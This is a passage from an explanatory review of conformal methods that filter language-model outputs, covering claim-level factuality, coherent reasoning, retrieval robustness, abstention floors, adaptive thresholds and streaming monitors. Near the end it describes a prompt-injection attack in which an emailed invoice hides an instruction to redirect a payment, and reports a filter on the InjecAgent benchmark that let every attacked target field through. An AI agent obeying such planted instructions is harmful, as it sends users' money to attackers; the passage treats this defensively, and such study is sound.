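The bound is marginal, so a filter can meet it while failing much more often on some topics than on others. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt and the answer.

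An ordinary quantile is the constant that minimises a lopsided penalty on the calibration scores. With α = 0.1, the penalty per unit of distance is nine times as large for scores above the constant as for scores below it, so the best constant leaves about a tenth of the scores above it. Cherian and colleagues replace the constant with a function of the features, fitted with the same penalty. They include the new case in the fit. Because its score is unknown, they try different values and use as the cutoff the largest one that does not exceed the threshold fitted with it.

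If the features indicate which groups a prompt belongs to, a randomised version of this threshold gives an error rate of exactly α within every group, averaged over calibration sets. The groups can overlap, but the user must choose them in advance. In the pharmacy, this could keep a filter that meets its overall target from failing on half of the questions about children.

The test compared a single threshold with an adaptive one on 8,516 biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of people with Wikipedia pages. With the single threshold, the error rate varied with how many views a person's page received. The error rate stayed close to the target in every group when the threshold was adaptive, because the filter kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. A biography counted as an error only if more than three false claims remained in it, because the ratings separated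 true claims from false ones so poorly that a stricter rule would have removed too much.

Their second method lets the risk level vary. For each medical question, they chose the level they expected to preserve at least 70% of the claims, and reported the resulting probability with the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well.

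An answer about a vaccine is more informative than an empty reply, but a 63% guarantee allows a 37% chance that the answer contains at least one false claim. A user who assumes every displayed answer has been checked gets much less protection than with a fixed 90% level.

Better ratings make it possible to keep more of an answer at the same level of accuracy. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four ratings to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed 90% level, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, which still means deleting most of the text.

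### Reasoning steps that depend on one another

Judging claims separately suits a biography, where most facts stand alone. In a calculation, however, a true step can become meaningless when the filter deletes the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a line. The ordinary filter deleted the second of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which began by setting the two expressions equal.

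An answer is coherently factual if each step follows from the steps before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. The method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. For each possible threshold, the filter removes the steps whose estimated risk is above the threshold, then every step that depends on a removed step. An answer with n steps therefore yields at most n + 1 candidate answers. For each labelled answer, calibration finds the risk level at which the candidates first stop being coherently factual. It then takes a corrected quantile of these levels.

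The bound on the error rate needs only exchangeability, so it holds even if GPT-4o draws the graphs badly. If people judge the candidate answers directly, bad graphs mainly make the filter remove more claims. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used labels that take less work to collect but rely on the graph. For these, annotators judged each step assuming that the steps it depends on were true. On MATH, a filter calibrated with these labels still met its targets when people judged the candidate answers directly. On FELM, a set of word problems with only these labels, the filter was somewhat off target.

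On MATH, the filter achieved 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims. The ordinary filter missed its targets under this stricter definition. Deleting unsupported steps from the ordinary filter's output produced coherent answers, but it overshot the target and removed more than necessary.

Filtered solutions are often incomplete, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also asked the model to fill in the gaps. At α = 5%, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% when it started from coherent fragments, but only to 26% when it started from the ordinary filter's output. The conformal bound does not cover the completed solutions, because the model writes the new steps after filtering. Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, instead check each step during generation and try another path when a step fails.

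GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles. The method therefore suits short arguments with a clear order.

### True answers that are no use

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as factual, just as an abstention counts as a success in GPS. The bound can therefore be valid even if the system gives no useful answers.

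In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents that a search has found. They assumed that the search had already given the model a suitable reference text.

Their experiments used biographies of 601 people with the matching Wikipedia pages, 1,050 MATH problems with notes on the required mathematics, and 1,000 items from Natural Questions with the passages that answer them. They tested 13 open models from four families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), with 135 million to 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano split the answers into claims, joined the claims that were kept, and judged whether each claim was true.

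They added four measures of usefulness to the usual ones. The table shows how each treats an empty answer.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality | Answers with no false claim | Counts as a success |
| Power | Share of true claims kept | Adds nothing |
| False positive rate | Share of false claims kept | Makes the filter look better |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | Counts as a failure |
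| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claim | Left out |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to answer the question | Counts as a failure |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, only where the unfiltered answer had enough | Counts as a failure if the filter removed what was needed |

An eighth measure, correctness, is one of the usual ones and is stricter. It compares the final answer with a known solution, so it doesn't work for biographies.

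The non-empty rate does not measure whether a filtered reply still answers the question. If only "Ibuprofen relieves pain" survives from the ibuprofen reply, the result is non-empty and true, but the customer still does not know the dose. Conditional sufficient correctness counts this as a failure of the filter because the unfiltered reply contained the dose.

Chen and colleagues found that many outputs became empty or uninformative as the target became stricter. At high target levels, filtering kept only a limited share of the true claims with every type of rating they tried. Conditional sufficient correctness can never be lower than sufficient correctness, because both measures count the same successes and the conditional one divides by a number of answers that is never larger. Chen and colleagues report this ordering in their results and take it as a sign that filtering largely preserves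 useful content. But a gap between the two measures shows that some answers were inadequate before filtering, and is weak evidence of how much the filter removed.

A small study with a newer model shows how much filtering can remove. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models could choose to search up to three times before answering. The study used 60 questions from each of three datasets, including HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence. Each set was split 100 times into 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing. The table gives the averages at a 95% target. The last column multiplies the non-empty rate by the share of non-empty answers whose claims were all supported.

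| Model | Dataset | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support | Questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% | about 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% | about 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% | about 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% | about 36% |
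| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% | about 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% | about 57% |

After filtering, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions count as fully supported, but this includes the 83% of answers that are empty. Filtering reduced the share of questions with a usable, fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%.

Of the answers that users would see, 11% still contained an unsupported claim, more than twice the nominal 5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which bounds the error rate over all questions asked, including those left with an empty answer. If a filter leaves only 17% of answers non-empty, a 5% bound over all questions allows up to 29% of the non-empty answers to contain an unsupported claim (0.05/0.17).

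Part of the loss comes from the small calibration set. With 30 questions, a 95% target requires the largest calibration score as the threshold, which gives a 96.8% guarantee (30/31). The way claims are rated probably matters more. Rehman and Yeh multiply each passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and take the highest product. The formula comes from *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2025). Similarity is a weak sign of truth, because a sentence containing "after two hours" can be very similar to one containing "after six hours".

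### Which ratings keep more of the answer

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of rating claims. In the first, a language model reads the reference and states its confidence in the claim. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging five responses improved the ratings. Step-by-step reasoning and quoting the supporting evidence did not reliably improve them. Larger models gave better ratings in the Llama family but worse ones in the Qwen3 family, and size made no consistent difference for SmolLM2.

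The second way uses an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. One version compares the claim with the whole reference. The other two compare it with each sentence, then either average the results or reject the claim if any sentence contradicts it. On biographies, the whole-document version matched or beat the language models' confidence ratings. On MATH, the confidence ratings kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, perhaps because a calculation can follow from a reference that never states its result.

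Scoring by entailment also takes much less computation. Chen and colleagues claim that it takes over 100 times less than gpt-oss-20b, but their estimates for a single call give a ratio of about 29 (1.44 × 10¹³ operations for gpt-oss-20b and 4.9 × 10¹¹ for the entailment model). Their claim may assume averaging five calls to gpt-oss-20b, which would bring the ratio to about 147.

### Answers from another model and planted errors

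Chen and colleagues tested the filters under distribution shift by calibrating them on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled GPT-4 examples and applying them to answers from other models. For comparison, they also calibrated the filters on 50 queries answered by the model under test.

When Qwen3-4B generated the answers, factuality could fall below the target with the GPT-4 data, especially at strict levels, and the drop was significant on MATH. Some of the entailment ratings still met the target but kept far fewer true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, these ratings degraded too, and the guarantee frequently failed on all three datasets. Both tests used the same entailment models, so their apparent robustness depended on which model's answers they rated. SmolLM2-360M also missed its targets, particularly on MATH and Natural Questions.

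The labeling standard changed along with the generator. Mohri and Hashimoto had checked the calibration claims by hand with Google and accepted subjective statements, while GPT-5-nano checked the test claims against a reference text and was instructed to reject ambiguous ones. The filter's threshold was therefore based on a different standard of truth from the one used in the test. The experiment shows that borrowed calibration data can break the guarantee, as the total-variation bound allows, but it does not show how much of the shortfall came from the new generator. Weighting the calibration cases can correct for a change in the prompts alone, as in *CoFact*, but this test also changed the answers and the labels.

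In their second test, the researchers used GPT-5-nano to rewrite true claims as plausible false ones. They kept a rewrite only if a model judged the error to be one it could have made. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers and left the calibration data unchanged. Factuality fell sharply as the replaced share rose, and on MATH it dropped rapidly even at 10%. Stricter targets could recover some of the lost factuality, but only by deleting many more true claims.

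The steep fall is understandable because the guarantee applies to whole answers, so a single remaining false claim makes an answer fail. If each answer has ten true claims, replacing 10% of them puts one false claim in every answer. A filter that catches nine out of ten planted claims would still fail on 10% of the answers from the planted claims alone. The test measures how badly the ratings handle convincing errors, but not how often a deployed model would make them.

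Chen and colleagues then planted errors in the calibration answers too, while keeping the share in the test answers at 25%. With a 10% share in calibration, factuality stayed far below the target. With 25%, the two sets were exchangeable again and factuality reached the target, as the theory predicts. With 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary. But even the matching 25% share left many more answers empty than in the test without planted errors, with the largest increase on MATH. Representative calibration data can restore the guarantee, but it doesn't help the rating model distinguish a convincing falsehood from a fact.

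### When a model judges the claims

In most of these later experiments, a language model judge supplied the labels, so the conformal bound limits how often a filtered answer contains a claim that the judge would label false. The bound does not account for the judge's own errors.

A filtered answer can contain a false claim in two ways. Either the judge would reject at least one of its claims, which happens with probability at most α, or the judge would pass the whole answer despite the false claim. Hence

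true error rate ≤ α + probability that the judge passes a filtered answer containing a false claim.

If α is 5% and the judge wrongly passes 8% of all filtered answers, the true error rate can be as high as 13%. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not reduce the 8%. If the judge rejects true claims, the filter only becomes stricter, so the bound still holds.

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano with two graduate students on 200 claims from the biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an individual human annotator.

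The comparison is fair, but the human standard is low. The students disagreed on 27% of the claims. If each claim is either true or false, one student was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least 13.5%. Agreement rates also combine wrongly passed and wrongly rejected claims, but only wrongly passed claims weaken the bound. The sample came from one dataset, so it provides little evidence about mathematical steps.

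Even an accurate judge can miss false claims in many answers. If each of an answer's ten surviving claims independently has a 1% chance of being false but passing the judge, the answer has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one such claim.

The second term may be larger still when the judge and the rating model make the same mistakes, because a false claim that gets past one is then likely to get past the other. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the same model wrote the answers, split them into claims and checked the claims. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge its own medical answers against reference responses, many of them also written by language models.

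People can estimate this term directly by checking a random sample of filtered answers. If they checked 300 and found 12 in which the judge had missed a false claim, the estimate would be 4%, and a nominal 5% bound would become about 9%, before allowing for sampling error. The sample has to come from the filter's output because the false claims that survive filtering are the most convincing, and the judge may be much more accurate on ordinary claims.

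## Withholding answers that may be wrong

Most of the bounds so far limit how often a question leads to a released error. Someone who has just received an answer cares about a different rate, the share of released answers that are wrong. A simple formula connects the two:

P(wrong, given released) = P(released and wrong) / P(released)

If a filter releases 20% of outputs, a 5% bound on the probability that an output is both released and wrong allows up to 25% of the released outputs to be wrong.

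The error rate among released answers is harder to control. A stricter threshold never releases more wrong answers, but it can raise the error rate if it withholds a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so its proof does not cover this rate.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) examines when a filter can keep this rate below a target. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher. It covers structured outputs, which a program can compare with a reference: names found in a text, data fields extracted from a document as JSON, short answers to questions, and multiple-choice answers. For short and multiple-choice answers, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For names and fields, the loss ranges from 0 to 1 depending on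 how well the extracted items match the correct ones. Each output has a score, which is higher when the output looks more reliable, and the filter releases every output that scores at least λ.

### The least a filter must withhold

Let μ be the base risk, the average loss if the filter released everything. Let M be the largest possible loss, α the target for the average loss among released outputs, and p the share of outputs the filter releases.

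The released outputs contribute at most αp to the overall average, because their own average is at most α. The withheld outputs contribute at most M(1 − p). Hence

μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

and rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

The largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters. When it extracts names from news stories, μ = 0.24, so with α = 0.10 and M = 1 the filter must withhold at least 15.6% of outputs. Withholding 14%, the difference between 24% and 10%, is not enough. If 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the filter withholds 14 of the wrong ones, 10 of the remaining 86 are still wrong, which is 11.6%.

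The floor applies to every filter, including one that identifies wrong answers without error. A better generator can lower the floor because it has a lower base risk, but a larger calibration set or a tighter bound cannot. For a model with 3 billion parameters on the same task, μ is 0.42 and the floor is 35.6%.

Real filters usually have to withhold more than the floor because their scores rank outputs imperfectly. If the scores are random, the released answers have an average loss of 0.24 at any threshold, so the filter can meet the 10% target only by releasing nothing. If the 10% limit instead applied to the share of all answers that are both released and wrong, the same filter could meet it by releasing about 42% of answers (0.10/0.24).

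Graded losses can also raise the minimum share of outputs that must be withheld. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25. The floor is one third, but even a perfect filter has to withhold half of the outputs, because withholding only the worst third would leave losses spread evenly between 0 and 0.67, with an average of 0.33, which is above the target.

### Testing thresholds from strict to permissive

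Kotte tests candidate thresholds on the calibration set. A candidate passes if the upper confidence limit on the average loss of the outputs it releases is at most α. Kotte calls this conformal risk control, although it uses confidence limits instead of the rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name.

Trying many thresholds on the same data normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The scan avoids this problem by testing candidates in order from strictest to most permissive and stopping at the first failure. The filter then uses the last threshold that passed.

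The scan cannot get past the first threshold in this order whose true released risk is above α unless that threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The chance that the scan certifies any unsafe threshold is therefore also at most δ, however many candidates there are. This guarantee is calibration-conditional, with δ = 0.1 in Kotte's experiments. It requires independent calibration cases, but it doesn't require the risk to fall as the threshold rises.

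The argument above depends on stopping at the first failure. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses a similar test to decide when a simple model can replace a complex one. Its scan starts at the most permissive threshold and continues after each failure until a threshold passes. With 20 unsafe thresholds and independent tests that each wrongly pass 10% of the time, at least one threshold would pass in 88% of cases. Real tests share much of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but the argument above no longer keeps it below 10%.

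### Three ways to compute the limit

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest limit, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss of n released outputs. This margin doesn't depend on how much the losses vary.

The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance σ² of the losses. It adds

√(2σ² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first term is small when errors are rare, and the second accounts for having to estimate the variance. If 15 of 500 released answers are wrong, Hoeffding's limit is 8.5% and Bernstein's is 6.3%. With more errors and fewer outputs, Bernstein's limit can be the higher one. In one of Kotte's examples, 21.6% of 222 released answers were wrong, and the limits were 29.8% for Hoeffding and 31.6% for Bernstein.

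The betting method treats the test as a series of bets that the risk is below α. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before looking at each loss r, it chooses a stake κ between 0 and 0.5 based on the earlier losses, then multiplies its wealth by 1 + κ(α − r). Losses below α increase the wealth and losses above α reduce it. If the true risk is α or more, the wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The threshold passes if the wealth reaches 10. Kotte repeats the test with 22 orderings of the data and uses the lowest final wealth, to prevent a lucky ordering from deciding the result.

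The table shows the minimum number of released calibration outputs each method needs to certify a threshold at δ = 0.1 when every output is correct. The last row is for the method Uddin and colleagues use, an exact count of yes-or-no errors.

| Method | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | 150 | 38 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 | 71 | 36 |
| Betting | 95 | 49 | 26 |
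| Exact binomial | 45 | 22 | 11 |

These minimums can make the scan stop too early. Kotte's rule allows it to start at a threshold that releases only 20 calibration outputs, which is too few for the first three methods to pass at any of these targets, even if all 20 outputs are correct. The scan then stops before it reaches thresholds with enough data. Starting at a threshold that releases more outputs would avoid this.

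### What the study could certify

Kotte tested six open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-3 and Ministral families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on eight datasets. The study used up to six scores per output, including the model's token probabilities and the share of ten extra samples that matched the answer. It tested 179 usable combinations of model, dataset and score at four targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%), for a total of 716 configurations. Each configuration used 60% of the data for calibration and 40% for testing.

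Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting method 80. The breakdown by task shows where they came from.

| Task | Average base risk | Configurations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 3% | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Name extraction | 46% | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Question answering | 62% | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
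| All | | 716 | 51 | 72 | 80 |

Nearly all the certificates are for JSON extraction, where the models made few mistakes and often met the target without a filter. Kotte acknowledges that this dataset uses templates, which may have made it easy. On the other seven datasets, the best method certified 8 of 628 configurations.

None of the certified configurations exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one of the betting method's 409 certificates exceeded its target, far fewer than the 10% the guarantee allows. The methods are conservative, which also helps explain why they certify so little.

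The abstention floor, which Kotte blames for the low counts, explains only part of them. At a 10% target, the floor averages 40% for name extraction, so a good filter could still release 60% of the outputs. Poor scores are a more direct cause. On the news dataset, a score based on token probabilities ranked a good output above a bad one about 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. A score based on agreement between samples did so 71% of the time there and 82% of the time on trivia questions. Combining the scores with a trained model barely improved the ranking and produced no new certificates. Sample size matters too. The JSON dataset has only 360 calibration outputs, too few for Hoeffding's bound to certify anything at the 5% target.

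Looser targets help somewhat. At a 40% target, the best method certified 28% of the combinations for name extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice. Kotte suggests using such filters for triage. An average loss of 40% would be far too high for answers that users rely on without checking.

The paper also compares its certified filters with thresholds tuned on the calibration data without a guarantee. At a 10% target, the tuned thresholds withheld about 85% of outputs and still missed the target in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. The certified filters withheld 7.5% and never missed it. But the figures for the certified filters cover only the configurations that passed, most of them JSON, while those for the tuned thresholds are averages over all eight datasets. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of which method would withhold less on a hard task.

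### Deploying the filter on another dataset

In the shift test, Kotte calibrated each filter on one dataset and deployed it on another without recalibrating. Kotte applied filters calibrated on news stories to social media posts or Wikipedia text, and filters calibrated on trivia questions to real Google searches. The test covered 16 such transfers, each with a 10% target. The base risk on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%.

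With the static threshold, the error rate exceeded the target on 14 of the 16 transfers. On the Google searches, for example, 44% of the answers released from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were wrong. On the other two transfers, the threshold withheld almost every answer.

Kotte also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives. It again exceeded the target on 14 of 16 transfers with each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. For the same Qwen model, 73% of the released answers were now wrong.

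### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed the method for prediction sets on data that change over time. It keeps the user's target α fixed but calibrates at a working level αₜ, which changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes the set larger and more cautious. Each success raises the level by 0.001, so nine successes undo the effect of one error.

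The long-run error rate follows from adding up the updates. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the intermediate values cancel:

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(tα − number of errors in t cases)

Dividing by γt shows that the average error rate differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γt). The working level also cannot drift far. Once it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, no error can occur, and the level rises again. Above 1 the set is empty, every case is an error, and the level falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the difference is at most

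(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γt).

This result requires no assumption about the data. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a starting level of 0.1, the limit after t cases is 181/t, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. The method did much better than this worst case in practice. On stock prices, its 90% sets kept close to 90% coverage over two-year windows, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed.

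Kotte's version moves the filter's threshold directly:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − lossₜ)

The loss counts as 0 if the filter withholds the output. The formula has the wrong sign for this filter, although it looks like the original. The filter releases outputs that score at least λ. An error makes the bracket negative and lowers λ, which loosens the filter when it should tighten. The paper's text describes the same behaviour, so this is not just a misprint in the formula. A correct version would add γ(lossₜ − α).

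The results look like those of a rule that adjusts the threshold in the wrong direction. Under such a rule, errors loosen the filter, which lets through more errors, until it releases nearly everything. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the adaptive filter released at least 90% of outputs even though the base risk was 45% or more. A filter that releases nothing has a loss of 0, so its threshold rises further and it continues to release nothing. The two transfers that met the target withheld essentially everything. The experiment therefore does not test the method of Gibbs and Candès.

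Kotte also reports that, under a more gradual shift, adaptive updates reduced the number of configurations with violations from 15 of 25 to 1. A rule that loosens after errors would be unlikely to produce that reduction. These figures come from an earlier run, which may have used a different rule or counted the risk differently.

### Why a long-run average is not enough

With the correct sign, the filter has its own long-run guarantee. If λ rises above the highest possible score of 1, the filter releases nothing and λ falls again, so λ never exceeds 1 + γ. By the same cancellation as before, the average loss over t questions is at most α + (1 + γ − λ₀)/(γt), where λ₀ is the starting threshold. But this bound does not limit the risk of the answers the filter is releasing now.

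The average loss counts withheld answers as successes. If it is 10% and the filter releases 20% of outputs, half of the released ones can be wrong. Suppose 75% of answers are wrong, as they were for the Qwen model on the Google searches, and the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The corrected rule would then release about 13% of answers, and 75% of those would be wrong. Kotte's conclusion that adaptive updates could not fix these transfers may therefore be right, although the experiment does not show it.

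If λ were updated only after released answers, withheld answers would not count toward the average. But then λ could not fall while the filter was withholding everything, so a run of errors could leave the filter withholding every answer permanently.

Because the target applies to the average loss, the filter can also release many errors in a row after a long period without any. Suppose the pharmacy's filter starts at λ = 0.95, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, and releases no errors on its first 900 questions. Each question lowers λ by 0.001, so λ ends at 0.05. The generator then starts giving wrong doses in answers rated 0.9. Each released error raises λ by only 0.009, so the filter releases 95 wrong answers in a row before it starts blocking them. The loss over all 995 questions is 9.5%, within the target. A larger step size would make the filter react faster to errors, but it would also loosen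 the filter faster during periods without them.

### A monitor that certified nothing

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that releases an answer only while it can certify a threshold. For each threshold, it tracks the average loss of all answers that scored high enough, whether or not it released them. It adds a margin to this average to get an upper limit that holds at every moment at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence limit holds at one moment fixed in advance, and will eventually fail if it is recomputed after every answer. The monitor uses the most permissive threshold whose limit is at most α, and withholds everything if there is none.

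On the 16 transfers, the monitor never exceeded the 10% target because it certified no threshold and released no answers. Withholding every answer is sensible when at least 40% of them are wrong, but any system that releases nothing would also meet the target.

The monitor was more useful on easier data. For JSON extraction with a 10% target, it released 388 of 600 outputs from a model that made no errors. It withheld the other 212, which is exactly how many error-free outputs it takes for the monitor's limit to fall below 10%. On news stories with a 40% target, it released 97% of outputs with an average loss of about 26%.

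The monitor needs full feedback, which means a verdict on every answer, including those it withholds. Without verdicts on withheld answers, the only way to find out whether a stricter or looser threshold had become safe would be to release answers. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist already handles the withheld questions and could check the generated replies at the same time. But someone would also have to check every released reply, and if those checks were fast enough to finish before release, the pharmacy would not need the filter.

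Kotte claims that full feedback makes it possible to control the released risk under any shift, and that feedback on released answers alone cannot. The proof of the second claim uses an adversary who makes the first released answer wrong. The same adversary defeats the monitor, because the monitor also has to release or withhold an answer before there is feedback on whether it is wrong.

The monitor's limit applies to all answers above a threshold, including the withheld ones. The average error over all of these answers can therefore stay low even if every released answer is wrong, provided that every withheld answer is correct. Real data are unlikely to behave this way, but a guarantee that holds under any shift has to cover this case.

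### A bound meant to hold at every moment

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) aim for a bound on released errors that holds throughout a changing stream. Their example is a hospital that runs its own medical model, retrains it every week, and has a contract allowing at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. The hospital cannot average its results with those of other hospitals or wait for a good quarter to make up for a bad week.

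Their method runs a separate betting test for each of 15 thresholds. For each answer that a threshold would release, its test gains wealth if the answer passes the check and loses wealth if it fails. The method certifies a threshold when its test's wealth reaches 30/δ, which is higher than 1/δ because there are 15 tests. It then releases answers using the most permissive certified threshold. Ville's inequality covers the whole history of each test, so checking the wealth after every answer does not weaken the guarantee.

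With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released answers then stays below

α + an allowance for drift + a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

at every moment, where N is the number of answers released so far. The margin is largest at the start. Even Hoeffding's inequality for a single moment would add 10.7 percentage points after 100 released answers and 3.4 after 1,000, at 90% confidence. The theorem therefore does not promise that the hospital will stay below 5% in its first weeks.

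The time needed to certify a threshold grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the gap between the actual error rate and the target. If the margin is half as large, certification needs about four times as much data. Khosravi and Huo prove that no test can improve on this rate.

The guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it has other conditions. The model and its score must not change between the time the model produces an answer and the time the verdict on it arrives. The error rate among released answers must not fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. A safe threshold must also stay safe for a set period, or the user must declare in advance how much it could worsen and add that amount to the bound.

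Like Kotte's monitor, the method normally checks withheld answers too. The checks can come later or cover only a random sample, though sampling slows certification in proportion. In a mathematics test, a check took 59 microseconds and generating an answer took about 17 seconds. A check that fast could run before release and block every failure. The method makes more sense when the check comes after the answer has gone out, as when a pharmacist reviews replies the next day.

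On eight benchmarks in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and science, the error rate among released answers never exceeded the target in 480 simulated streams. At the paper's highlighted targets of 5% to 25%, the method released 53% of answers on average. On legal questions, it released half of the answers and cut the error rate from 34% to about 20%. The method also stayed within its targets in 100 streams from five further tests on four base models, in which the researchers retrained the model along the way. The researchers lengthened these streams by repeating the data in shuffled order, which spreads out any change over time and makes the test easier.

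In a harder test, the answers came in 16 deliberately unfavourable orders, with ten streams for each order. Khosravi and Huo ran several other methods on the same streams.

| Method | Streams that exceeded the target | Orders in which it released nothing | Average error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 | 4.2% |
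| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 | 13.7% |
| Releasing everything | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 | 25.3% |

Adaptive conformal inference nearly halved the error rate but exceeded the target at some point in most streams, as expected, since it controls only a long-run average. Conformal Selective Acting never exceeded the target, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16 orders. The paper nevertheless claims that Conformal Selective Acting is the only method tested that both stays within the target and keeps releasing answers in every setting. The 3.2% average also includes those nine orders as having no errors. Over the other seven, it is about 7.3%.

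The hardest condition to meet is that safe thresholds stay safe. The main version of the method never withdraws a certificate. If the pharmacy's filter had certified a threshold before the chain began selling a new medicine, it would keep using that threshold no matter how many wrong doses followed. In one of the tests with retraining, the most permissive safe threshold fell three times in eight rounds.

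A second version cancels all certificates at scheduled times and then recertifies. Khosravi and Huo estimate that recertifying takes 100 to 400 answers. They recommend doing this every 1,000 to 2,000 answers for moderate shifts and every 200 to 500 for models that change quickly. At the shorter intervals, recertifying could take up most or all of the interval.

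## Checking tool calls and robot motions before they run

A language model agent acts through tool calls, each of which names an operation, such as making a payment, and fills in fields such as the recipient and the amount. A robot controlled by a generative model acts through the motions the model proposes. A filter can check either kind of output before it runs, and a conformal threshold can bound how often a bad one gets through. But a marginal guarantee averages over everything the filter checks, so it can hold even if serious errors, though rare, are still far too frequent.

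### One budget for all fields

Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice that arrived by email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send the money to a different account. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The filter must let the agent read the amount from the email without letting the email change the account.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of a tool call by role. A target field holds the destination of an action, such as an account or recipient. Other roles include credentials, commands and content, such as the body of an email. A field counts as violated if untrusted text changed its value against the user's intent.

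About 12% of the fields in their data are targets. Suppose a filter has a budget of 1% across all fields, so it may let through 10 violated fields in 1,000. If all 10 are targets, 8.3% of the 120 targets are violated and the filter still meets its budget. In general, a budget of α across all fields allows a violation rate of up to α/p in a role that makes up a share p of them.

More calibration data does not solve this if the data record only how many fields in each call were violated. Rahman and colleagues prove it by comparing two situations with identical scores and violation counts. Every violation is in a content field in the first situation and in a target field in the second. A method that uses only totals has to treat both alike. To keep target violations below 1%, it must therefore keep all violations below 0.12%, so it blocks more calls than necessary when nobody is attacking the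 targets.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, a filter designed to keep the overall violation rate below 10% achieved 2.9%, but it let through every attacked target field.

### A budget for each role

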